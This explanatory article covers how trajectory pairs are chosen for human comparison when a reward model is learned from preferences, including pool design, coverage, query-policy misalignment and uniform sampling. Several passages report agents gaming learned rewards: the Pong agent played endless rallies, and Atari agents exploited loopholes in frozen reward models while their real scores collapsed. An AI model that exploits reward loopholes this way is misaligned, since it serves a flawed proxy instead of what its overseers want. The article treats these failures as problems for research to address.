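# Choosing which trajectories to show people when learning a reward from preferences

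## What has to be chosen before a person compares two trajectories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. Someone has to write the function that computes the reward, and for many tasks this is the hard part. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to define good scrambling as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and with a rough approximation, the robot often learns to earn the reward without doing what people want.

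Preference-based reward learning replaces a hand-written reward function with a reward model fitted to human judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Two groups introduced the idea independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a broader term that also covers ratings, corrections and other kinds of feedback, and its best-known application is fine-tuning large language models.

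### The training loop

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of an agent's states and actions. People usually watch a segment, which is a short stretch of a trajectory, rather than the whole trajectory. A query is one request for a judgement, normally "which of these two segments is better?"

Christiano and colleagues run three processes asynchronously. In the first, the agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to maximise the reward that the current reward model predicts. The second takes pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person. The third refits the reward model to every answer collected so far and passes it back to the first. Because no process has to finish before another continues, the agent can gather a lot of experience between human answers.

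The person watches two clips and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. In the last case the system discards the query. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query. The clip length was a compromise, because longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, while raters shown very short clips spent most of their time working out what was happening.

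For a language model, a trajectory is a response to a prompt. Theoretical work usually treats the whole response as a single action, so the reward model gives it one number, and the two responses in a query answer the same prompt.

### From answers to a reward model

The reward model assigns a reward to each step. Its outputs summed over a segment are that segment's predicted return, written $\hat R(\sigma)$ for a segment $\sigma$. To connect predicted returns with human answers, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It gives the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 as

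$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\hat R(\sigma^2) - \hat R(\sigma^1)\big)}.$$

Suppose the predicted returns are 3 and 2. Then the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 0 gives 0.5. Returns of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, because only the difference enters the formula.

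Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that its predicted probabilities match the recorded answers. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over all answered queries, and $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example above, an answer in favour of the first segment adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. The opposite answer adds 1.31 and pushes the two predicted returns towards each other, and then past each other, with nearly three times the force. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since human raters slip at some constant rate however obvious the question. That turns 0.73 into 0.71,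 and it stops any single answer from counting as near-impossible.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) note in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a binary comparison conveys only one bit, and that a person who sees two poor behaviours can at best mark them as equal but can't record that both are bad. This is one reason they collect ratings instead. Comparison labels only describe differences between the segments people were shown, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

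Much of the evidence about selection comes from experiments that replace people with a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries using a known reward function. Its answers are instant, and experimenters can measure the trained agent against the true reward. The simplest version always prefers the segment with the higher true return. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this field, added five flawed versions: one answers at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one gives more weight to the end of the clip, one skips queries in which both segments score too low, and one declares a tie when the scores are close. These models are still in use; *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five to a task in which users label one segment at a time. For language models, *Efficient Exploration at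 Scale* (2026) draws each simulated choice from the Bradley-Terry probability given by a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. How far such results carry over to people varies by task. On the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where the humans did better because their instructions mentioned standing upright. Close calls are also no harder for a simulated teacher than other queries, so rules that tend to pick them look better in simulation than they would with people.

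### How few of the possible questions anyone can ask

The pool is the set of unlabelled trajectories or segments from which queries may come, and the budget is the number of judgements the project can collect. A pool of $N$ segments contains $N(N-1)/2$ possible pairs. For $N = 1{,}000$ that is 499,500 pairs, which would take a person about 555 hours at four seconds each. If each segment lasts two seconds, this pool holds only 33 minutes of behaviour, while Christiano and colleagues had in mind systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their budgets were 700 human answers on the robotics tasks and 5,500 on Atari games, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a far smaller budget,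 starting from ten labelled pairs and generating the remaining labels automatically.

Most of the 499,500 answers would be redundant. A perfectly consistent judge could rank a thousand segments with fewer than 10,000 comparisons, because many answers follow from others, and a reward model that generalises well needs fewer still. It is hard to tell in advance which comparisons are worth asking for. Active learning, the study of how a learner should choose its own training examples, offers many criteria, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that random selection has performed comparably in some experiments, and they consider it an open question which to prefer and when.

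The designer first chooses a pool of behaviour, which may be everything the agent has ever done, as in the buffer that Lee and colleagues use, only its recent behaviour, or material from other sources. The designer then decides whether to draw segments from the pool uniformly or based on predicted return, the reward model's confidence, or the information expected from the answer. Each segment also needs a partner, and even an interesting segment can make a useless question if it is paired with a near-copy. Many systems combine drawing and pairing by scoring whole pairs. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show and kept those on which three separately trained reward models disagreed most.

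Queries usually go out in batches, and the reward model does not change until the answers return. If a rule scores each query separately, its top choices may be near-duplicates. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that most work does little to coordinate the queries within a batch. The remaining decision is how to check whether the labels cover the behaviour that matters and whether the agent trained on them is any better. Mistakes early in this sequence are hard to repair later. For example, if the pool contains no successful attempt at the task, no rule for selecting from the pool can supply one.

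### Online and offline collection

Kharyal and colleagues distinguish two ways of gathering feedback. In the online setting, people label some of the agent's latest trajectories from time to time while it is still learning, the reward model is updated, and the agent trains on the new version. In the offline setting, the trajectories come from a static dataset, and the agent trains only after the reward model is finished. The choice of which trajectories to show matters in both settings. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a case in which the trajectories are fixed but a person is available to compare them, and the aim is to find a good policy with as few queries as possible. For choosing queries, the two settings differ in whether the pool of trajectories keeps changing as the agent improves.

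Christiano and colleagues tested training without that renewal by gathering all the labels at the start, and the agent performed poorly. On the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. They attribute this to the agent visiting different states as it learns, so that a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can produce strange behaviour. In their full system, they spread the queries over the whole of training at a falling rate, which dropped by about half each time the number of steps doubled. The exact schedule seems to matter less than spreading the queries over training. Lee and colleagues compared constant, falling and rising rates with the same total number of queries, and found that in most environments neither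 varying rate did much better than the constant one.

There is also a theoretical case for renewal. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They compare a learner trained only on pairs from the initial model with one that collects each batch on-policy, meaning from the current version of the model. The number of labels needed to bring the error in the model's parameters down to $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case for the first learner, but as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for the second. To cut the error by a factor of ten, the first learner therefore needs a hundred times as many labels, while the second needs only a fixed number more. The proof assumes a simple class of policies, answers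 that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and batches above a certain size, so the gap in a real project could be much narrower. Online collection also requires people to be available while training runs. Kim and colleagues give the cost and delay of human feedback as the reason preference datasets for language models are typically fixed in advance.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "online" differently, for methods in which the language model generates fresh responses during training but every human label comes from a fixed dataset. Under the definition of Kharyal and colleagues, this is offline collection.

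### Coverage and diversity

Diversity and coverage are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably when arguing about selection. Diversity is how different the labelled queries are from one another. Coverage is how much of the range of behaviour that matters appears in the labelled data or is close to something that does.

A batch of twenty segments from a four-legged robot learning to walk can be very diverse and still contain no walking. The robot might topple forwards in one segment, roll onto its back in another, and in others spin on the spot, drag itself along by one leg, or lie still and twitch. A person can rank these failures, and the reward model may learn that dragging is better than twitching, but the answers don't provide information about what separates a good gait from a mediocre one. The skipping teacher in B-Pref would discard many of these pairs.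 Conversely, if the robot's current policy produces almost the same shuffle every time, twenty nearly identical clips cover what that policy does, despite having hardly any diversity.

Coverage therefore has to be measured against a target policy, unlike diversity. Song and colleagues define coverage using the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy of interest gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mu(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the process that generated the data gives it. The data cover the policy if the largest value of this ratio, over all prompts and responses, is below some constant $C$. If the policy gives a response 20% of the time and the data source gives it 1% of the time, the ratio is 20. If the data source never gives that response, the ratio is infinite, and more labels from the same source will not help.

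At least three targets are in use for what the labelled segments should represent. One is the pool, meaning everything that was available for labelling. Another is the behaviour of the current policy. The practical argument for this target is that queries about states the agent may never visit are wasted, as Kaufmann and colleagues warn. The third is the behaviour of good policies, which most of the theory concerns. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove that a learner can match any target policy with a manageable number of comparisons if the offline data cover that policy, and their lower bounds indicate that some condition of this kind is unavoidable.

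How much the data must cover depends on the training method. Song and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation needs data that cover every possible policy. For reinforcement learning on a reward model, with a penalty that keeps the agent near its starting policy, data that cover the policies near that starting policy are enough.

Early in training, the targets differ widely. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and Lee and colleagues remark that its behaviour gives queries with little variety, so a teacher can convey little by answering them. At that stage, a modest number of labels may cover the pool and the current policy almost completely but not cover good policies at all. Techniques meant to widen the range do not always work. *PB²* (2025) found in its experiments that training several reward models instead of one produced little variety in the agent's behaviour,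 and it trains a population of different agents to fix this. In the Pong experiment, the early labels may have covered the early agent well enough, but it was a later agent that played the endless rallies.

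## Deciding which trajectories are eligible

People can correct a later agent's mistakes only if they see clips of that agent, so the pool has to contain enough of them. Suppose the current policy produced 50 of the 1,000 trajectories in the pool. A batch of 20 pairs drawn uniformly at random contains 40 clips, and on average two of them will show the current policy. About 13% of such batches will contain none ($0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$). People can compare two of the agent's current habits only when both clips in a pair come from the current policy, and such a pair appears about once in twenty batches.

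A cleverer rule for drawing pairs has the same problem. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, which here means 200. About 61% of the time, none of those pairs would contain two clips from the current policy, so no ranking could select one. The problem also gets worse over time if trajectories are never removed from the pool. With 50 new trajectories between feedback sessions, the current policy's share of the pool is 5% after 20 sessions and 1% after 100.

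### Where eligible trajectories come from

A rollout is a trajectory made by running a policy in the environment. Some systems draw queries only from the agent's recent rollouts, which show its current behavior. Kharyal and colleagues, for example, keep the 50 most recent trajectories. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent continues to learn from. Drawing queries from the whole buffer shows people more varied behavior, but much of that behavior may come from policies the agent has abandoned.

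Exploratory rollouts come from a policy that seeks out unfamiliar states instead of trying to do the task. They can widen the pool early on, when the agent's ordinary behaviour varies little. A fixed dataset needs no new rollouts, which helps when running the agent is slow or dangerous. A selection rule can search the dataset for useful comparisons, but it can't add behaviour that the dataset lacks. A program can also generate artificial trajectories without running any policy, so the pool can include outcomes that nobody would want to cause.

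### Varied behaviour before the first query

An untrained agent's clips are monotonous, so the widely used system PEBBLE (2021) has the agent explore for a while before anyone answers a query.

During this phase the agent tries to maximise state entropy, $\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$, where $p(s)$ is the share of its time it spends in state $s$. An agent that never leaves one state has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its time equally between four states has an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can tabulate $p(s)$ directly. PEBBLE uses the distance to neighbouring states instead. For each state $s$ that the agent reaches, the program finds the $k$-th nearest state among those already visited, $s^{(k)}$, and gives the agent the reward

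$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert.$$

A state in a crowded region earns little, and a state far from everything the agent has seen earns a lot.

The agent trains on this reward for about 10,000 steps, roughly 1% of the million steps that benchmark runs often last. This phase uses no human feedback. PEBBLE then draws its first queries uniformly from the exploratory trajectories. The reward model has no answers to learn from yet, so its estimates of which queries are informative would be arbitrary. The first trajectories people see therefore depend entirely on what is in the pool.

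In an experiment that removed parts of the system one at a time, pre-training improved results for a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. It also helped Preference PPO, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer on-policy algorithm, on the four-legged robot and on a two-legged walker, so the benefit isn't limited to PEBBLE's own learning algorithm. Pre-training has since become a routine first step. Lee and colleagues used it with every algorithm they benchmarked, so their comparison of drawing rules starts from a varied pool and doesn't show how well the rules would work on a monotonous one.

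*S-EPOA* (2024) also begins with unsupervised pre-training, but its policy takes an extra input that selects a skill. The pre-training is again meant to produce distinguishable behaviour before people start judging.

The entropy reward does not depend on the task. A robot earns as much for waving its legs in a new way while lying on its back as it does for taking a first step. Pre-training makes the early queries more diverse, but it improves coverage of good policies only if exploration happens to reach states that such policies visit. Expert demonstrations would supply those states directly, but Lee and colleagues point out that suitable ones are often too expensive to obtain.

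### Query-policy misalignment

As training goes on, the pool fills with behaviour the agent no longer produces. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that rules designed to find informative queries have often done little better than random choice because their queries concern behaviour the current policy is unlikely to produce. The paper calls this query-policy misalignment.

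Hu and colleagues' demonstration uses an agent that moves around a square. It starts at (1, 1), can change each coordinate by up to 1 per step, and should reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, and a simulated teacher uses it to compare five-step segments. The teacher answers eight queries in total, one at a time. They ran PEBBLE with uniform selection, with selection by ensemble disagreement, and with selection from recently collected segments only. The first query was uniform in all three cases. In a plot of the third to fifth queries, the segments chosen by uniform selection and by disagreement typically lay outside the area that the current policy visited. The agent that received feedback on recent segments learned much better than the other two.

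Uniform selection misses the current policy for the reason given in the example of 1,000 trajectories. Selecting by disagreement misses it because the score doesn't account for whether the agent still behaves as it does in a clip. The reward models in the ensemble train on the same answers, so they tend to agree about clips that resemble labelled ones and can differ freely about the rest. If the agent once wandered into a far corner of the environment, the models may still disagree about that corner long after the agent has stopped going there. Labelling clips from it would make the reward model more accurate overall, but the agent may never need that accuracy.

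Hu and colleagues address this by shrinking the pool to the latest $N$ trajectories and drawing segments from it uniformly, with $N = 10$ on most tasks. PEBBLE's pool in their comparison held the latest 100. Running the current policy just to produce clips for people to judge is another option, but it would require extra experience. Hu and colleagues' full method, QPA, also takes half of the agent's training data from the recent trajectories and cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips that keep the original label.

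They support the idea with a bound on how far wrong the agent can be about its own prospects. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and let $\alpha$ be the average error the agent adds when it estimates future reward from that model. Future rewards count for less by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. The agent's estimate of its long-run reward then differs from the truth, on average, by at most

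$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1. Mistakes about states the policy never visits don't appear in the bound, which is the argument for using the budget on recent behaviour. However, the bound only covers how well the current policy is evaluated, so it gives no guarantee about the states that a better policy would visit.

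The main tests cover six tasks in which simulated bodies walk, run or stand, and three in which a robot arm opens or unlocks something. A simulated teacher answered all queries. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five runs, with robot arm results as success rates in percent. The last column is for an agent trained directly on the true reward.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
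|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Door unlock | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 |
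| Drawer open | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 65 ± 43 | 92 |
| Door open | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 84 ± 15 | 100 |

The return doubled on the two walker tasks. On the walking task, QPA reached 672 with 60 queries, while PEBBLE reached 571 with 150. The gains on the other locomotion tasks were between 21% and 36%. On the three robot-arm tasks, the gains were five to seven percentage points, with standard deviations of around 40, so they could easily be chance.

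The table doesn't isolate the effect of the pool, because QPA changes several things at once. In a separate test on the walker and cheetah tasks, Hu and colleagues changed only PEBBLE's query selection. The selected segments became much more probable under the current policy, and the agents improved considerably. This test doesn't isolate the effect of the pool either, because it both narrowed the pool and replaced disagreement-based selection with uniform sampling.

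### What a recent-only pool leaves out

Hu and colleagues tested this more directly by drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the entire replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. Performance on the locomotion tasks declined, whereas the mixture should have improved it if comparisons of old behaviour were useful. They argue that a search through the whole buffer finds high-reward behaviour only by luck, and that the budget is too small to make up for the queries that miss it.

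The window can also be too narrow. In tests with windows of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories, 50 brought no improvement on the running quadruped, but 5 was not reliably better than 10. Hu and colleagues suggest that two clips from a very small pool are likely to resemble each other, which makes comparing them uninformative. They used windows of 30 and 60 for the robot arm, so the window may need tuning for a new task.

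Earlier labels stay in the training set, so the reward model still learns from clips that were recent when people saw them. Other clips are never shown because their trajectories leave the window between feedback sessions. An episode on the locomotion tasks lasts 1,000 steps, so ten trajectories cover the last 10,000 steps. On the walker and cheetah tasks, feedback sessions came every 20,000 steps, so half of all trajectories were never available to show. On the quadruped tasks, sessions came every 30,000 steps, and the share was two thirds.

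The agent still trains on this unseen material, using rewards from the reward model. If the model overrates some old behaviour, the agent may drift back to it, making it recent and eligible again. People can then correct the error, but only while some of the feedback budget is left. Hu and colleagues saw improvement stall on some tasks after the last feedback session. A recent-only pool also relies on the agent to discover better behaviour by itself. Performance suffered when Hu and colleagues removed the part of the learning algorithm that encourages varied actions.

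Later work only partly confirms the gain. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ran both systems as baselines for its own method on six robot-arm tasks, using a simulated teacher, five runs per task and the settings from the original papers. After a million steps, PEBBLE and QPA both averaged 53% success. QPA was ahead on pressing a handle (80% against 42%), opening a window and locking a door, level on opening a door, and behind on closing a window (26% against 60%). It was also behind on unlocking a door (28% against 52%), where the original tests had put it slightly ahead.

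The difference may arise because walking is repetitive, so almost any recent clip shows the whole task. A robot arm may succeed once and then fail for many episodes, and a short window of recent experience soon excludes the success. Results from Lee and colleagues also suggest that misalignment doesn't fully explain why clever selection rules disappoint. They drew from all stored experience on the walking quadruped, and selection by disagreement still beat uniform selection.

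The evidence for using a recent pool is fairly good for locomotion. In a small trial where the researchers themselves gave 100 answers on the running cheetah, QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. For tasks with rare successes, a recent pool is a reasonable default to test, and a project could also keep successful old trajectories eligible. This differs from the 20% and 50% experiments, which mixed in random old clips.

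### Screening clips by content

Clips can also be excluded for reasons other than age. Ni and colleagues screen for movement, because a clip in which the robot barely moves can have high uncertainty and still be useless to a human rater. Their program samples pairs from the whole replay buffer and measures how widely the robot's hand positions spread within each clip. It keeps the pairs with the most spread, then chooses from these the pairs whose main directions of movement differ. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting states that are common in the preference data but rare in its own experience. Together, the screen and the bonus raised PEBBLE's average success from 53% to 86%. A pool that includes old clips can therefore work well with the right filter, although the bonus also changes what enters the pool. A movement filter would work poorly for a task such as standing still, since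 it would discard the best clips.

*STAIR* (2025) excludes pairs whose clips come from different stages of a task, such as reaching for a handle and pulling it. It measures the temporal distance, or how far apart two states are in time, between the clips' first states, between their last states, and between each clip's first state and the other's last state. If the sum of these four distances is large, the clips probably belong to different stages, and *STAIR* drops the pair.

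If this filter were applied strictly, every query would compare two clips from the same stage. Adding a constant to all predicted rewards in one stage would then change both returns equally, so the Bradley-Terry formula would predict the same answers. The labels would therefore not determine whether pulling the handle is worth more than reaching for it, and the agent might have no reason to move on. Some comparisons across stages are needed to fix this, even if people find them awkward.

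### Imagined trajectories

For some tasks, collecting real trajectories is expensive or dangerous, particularly if they must include bad behaviour. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) make up the trajectories instead. Their method, EARS, has two language models discuss the task and write a small set of reward features, which are functions that each measure something relevant. For setting pandemic restrictions, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The models also guess the lowest and highest totals each feature could reach over a whole trajectory.

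An imagined trajectory is a list of totals, one for each feature. The program draws each total independently and uniformly from that feature's guessed range. For example, a feature that runs from 0 to 1 at each step of a 192-step pandemic has a total between 0 and 192. The program generates many pairs of trajectories and shows people the pair on which its current reward estimates disagree most. The two trajectories may differ in at most two features, which makes them easier to compare. The reward model is a weighted sum of the features, and people's answers determine the weights.

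Independent draws separate features that always change together in real data. Suppose strictness and critical cases rise and fall together in every recorded trajectory, so that two trajectories always differ by the same amount $\Delta$ on both. The gap in predicted return is then $(w_1 + w_2)\Delta$, so weights of $-3$ and $-1$ fit the answers as well as $-1$ and $-3$, although they imply opposite priorities. An imagined pair that differs only in critical cases separates the two weights. The draws can also produce every combination within the ranges, including disasters, so they cover, in Song and colleagues' sense, any policy whose totals fall inside those ranges. If a guessed range is too narrow, policies outside it have no coverage.

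Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. They scored each reward function by how well its ranking of 500 real trajectories agreed with the true ranking, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For the same number of labels, EARS did substantially better than a standard reward model trained on real trajectories. EARS also matched or beat a second model that was given the feature totals of real trajectories. Both of the other models used neural networks and uniformly drawn pairs, while EARS used a simpler model and chose its queries by disagreement, so the imagined pool may not account for all of its advantage.

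The score depends heavily on the choice of features. When the program drew values for the raw observations instead, the score on the insulin task fell from 0.74 to 0.44 under one true reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 under another. The reward estimates can disagree indefinitely about the many irrelevant quantities in the raw observations, so the program asks queries about them that don't improve the result.

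Many of the imagined trajectories are physically impossible. For example, a draw might combine no restrictions with almost no critical cases. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, an answer about an impossible pair still constrains the weights. If it isn't, perhaps because deaths jump once hospitals are full, answers about impossible trajectories can make the learned weights less accurate for possible ones. Some of the limited number of questions may also be used on trade-offs that won't arise under any policy.

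The experiments don't measure how people would handle this, since all the labels came from a simulated teacher or a language model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason meaningfully about trajectories that could never happen. The true reward applies only to real states, so they gave the simulated teacher a substitute that could judge imagined totals. They fitted it to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they later used for scoring, which probably makes the results look better than they should. They also trained no agents on the learned rewards, because training took too many resources, so we don't know whether EARS leads to better behaviour.

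A rater who sees only totals is also limited to the features that someone thought to include. In Hu and colleagues' cheetah trial, the simulated teacher used only forward speed, so it ranked a cheetah sliding on its back above one standing still. Human raters who watched the clips could see the posture, and the agent they trained ran more naturally.

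## Uniform sampling

The simplest way to choose queries is to draw pairs of segments from a pool at random, with every segment equally likely. This needs no reward model, so it works from the first query. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, train a drone to perform stunts and pair its trajectories at random until they have enough answers to fit a first reward model. Many more sophisticated rules also use uniform draws to get their candidates. *UBP2* (2026), for example, draws pairs of segments from the replay buffer, then ranks them by predicted reward and uncertainty.

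### Trajectories, segments or pairs

Sampling uniformly from trajectories and sampling uniformly from segments give different results when trajectories vary in length. Suppose a hopping robot has made 100 attempts, falling after 50 steps in 90 of them and continuing for 1,000 steps in the other 10. A 25-step segment can start at 26 places in a short attempt and at 976 in a long one. If the program picks a trajectory uniformly and then a random segment from it, 10% of the segments come from the long attempts. If it picks uniformly from all possible segments, 81% do.

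Sampling over segments helps here because good attempts last longer. On a task that ends as soon as the agent succeeds, such as reaching a target, failures last longest and would fill most of the batch. Both methods also undersample the start and end of each attempt. The last step of a 1,000-step attempt appears in only one of its 976 segments, while a step in the middle appears in 25, so people rarely see exactly how an attempt ended.

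A program can also draw uniformly from a list of ready-made pairs. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) does this with a database of 10,000 queries in a driving experiment. The draws then follow the database's distribution, which reflects any filter its makers applied.

Uniform sampling can also show people the same behaviour more than once, though this is a smaller problem. The open-source library `imitation` draws segments with replacement, so its training script usually gathers more experience than the clips need. Merk and colleagues use each trajectory at most once. Drawing 40 times with replacement from a pool of 100 trajectories gives about 33 different ones, compared with 40 when drawing without replacement.

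### What uniform sampling guarantees

If some kind of behaviour makes up 5% of the pool, it will make up 5% of the clips on average. For 200 clips, that average is 10 examples, but the actual number varies by chance and is usually between 4 and 16.

Uniform sampling shows people each behaviour as often as it occurs in the pool, however bad the reward model is. A rule that picks pairs on which an ensemble disagrees will miss a mistake that all the models share. Uniform sampling also makes the reward model easier to test. If the project sets aside some of the labels at random, the error on those labels estimates the error over the whole pool. Labels from a rule that picks difficult pairs would make the model look worse than it is on ordinary ones.

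However, the guarantee concerns the pool, not the behaviour of good policies. For example, a pool of 100 trajectories of equal length (80 poor, 15 middling and 5 good) has 4,950 possible pairs of different trajectories.

| Pair | Possible pairs | Share of draws | Expected in 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and poor | 3,160 | 63.8% | 128 |
| Poor and middling | 1,200 | 24.2% | 48 |
| Poor and good | 400 | 8.1% | 16 |
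| Middling and middling | 105 | 2.1% | 4 |
| Middling and good | 75 | 1.5% | 3 |
| Good and good | 10 | 0.2% | 0.4 |

Only 9.8% of queries include a good trajectory. With 200 queries, there is about a two-in-three chance that nobody compares two good trajectories. It would take nearly 1,500 queries to have a 95% chance of at least one such comparison.

This may not matter much early in training. About a third of the queries compare trajectories from different groups, which is enough to teach the reward model that walking is better than falling over. Comparisons between two poor trajectories can also show which failures come closest to success. Later, the agent has to choose between a decent gait and an excellent one, but the labels contain almost no information about which is better.

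Comparisons with poor behaviour can't easily fill the gap. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100. The reward model learns how far apart 11 and 100 are only if it happens to receive pairs that link them through intermediate rewards. If people sometimes make mistakes, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the error rate gives some information about the size of a difference, but very little when the difference is large. A difference of 5 in return gives a 99.3% chance of the expected answer and a difference of 7 gives 99.9%, so telling them apart would take hundreds of answers.

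*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) found a similar pattern with queries in which a designer chooses between reward functions instead of clips. The advantage of selecting queries deliberately rather than at random grew as learning went on, probably because a random query seldom reduces the little uncertainty that is left.

Renewing the pool as the agent improves can make poor trajectories the rare ones. If recent trajectories become 80% good, 15% middling and 5% poor, the percentages in the table reverse, and 63.8% of queries compare two good trajectories. A robot that falls once in a hundred attempts may still need correction, but uniform sampling rarely selects the falls for comparison.

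### Uniform selection on Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues used uniform selection to train agents on nine Atari games. Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a reward model for 50 million steps, split into 500 equal rounds. After each round, the program sampled 25-step clips (about 1.7 seconds) uniformly from the new experience. The largest budget was 6,800 labels, with 500 collected at the start and the rest at a decreasing rate. In most runs, a simulated teacher gave the labels.

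They would have preferred to select clips by the reward model's uncertainty. But when they tried the ensemble method of Christiano and colleagues, it did no better than uniform sampling and slowed the updates to the reward model, so they trained a single model instead. They give no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear how close the two methods were or whether the result varied between games. The result agrees with the original experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where selecting clips by ensemble disagreement made performance worse on some tasks.

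Uniform sampling at this scale shows people very little of what happens. After the initial 500 labels, the average round supplied about 13 pairs, or 25 clips, which together covered 0.6% of the round. An event that lasts one step would have to happen about 160 times in a round to appear in one clip on average.

The most damaging errors in a reward model tend to become common, because an agent that has found a loophole uses it again and again. Random clips from the latest round are therefore likely to include the loophole, even if the reward model is confident that the behaviour is good. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed. When labelling continued throughout training, the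 researchers saw no persistent exploitation of this kind. The experiment compared only continued labelling with none, so another selection rule might have caught the loopholes sooner.

In games with rare rewards, the pool can lack successes. Without the expert recordings, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to poor exploration, which leaves people with near-identical clips to compare. Starting from an agent that had imitated an expert added better behaviour to the pool.

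They also used the recordings to create labels without asking people. The program paired each clip in the initial batch with a random clip of expert play and marked the expert's clip as better, so 500 initial pairs produced 1,000 extra ones. In the example pool, this would be like adding many comparisons between a poor trajectory and a good one. The extra labels improved results on Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, where exploration is hard, but worsened them on Breakout, where the expert had played badly. Asking for comparisons between two expert clips made no difference, so a shortage of comparisons among good clips doesn't seem to have held the agents back on these games.

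### LEMUR: which clips, and how long

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with *LEMUR*, a system for several teachers with conflicting preferences. It fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers and trains a set of policies that balance the teachers' preferences differently. By default, it draws queries uniformly.

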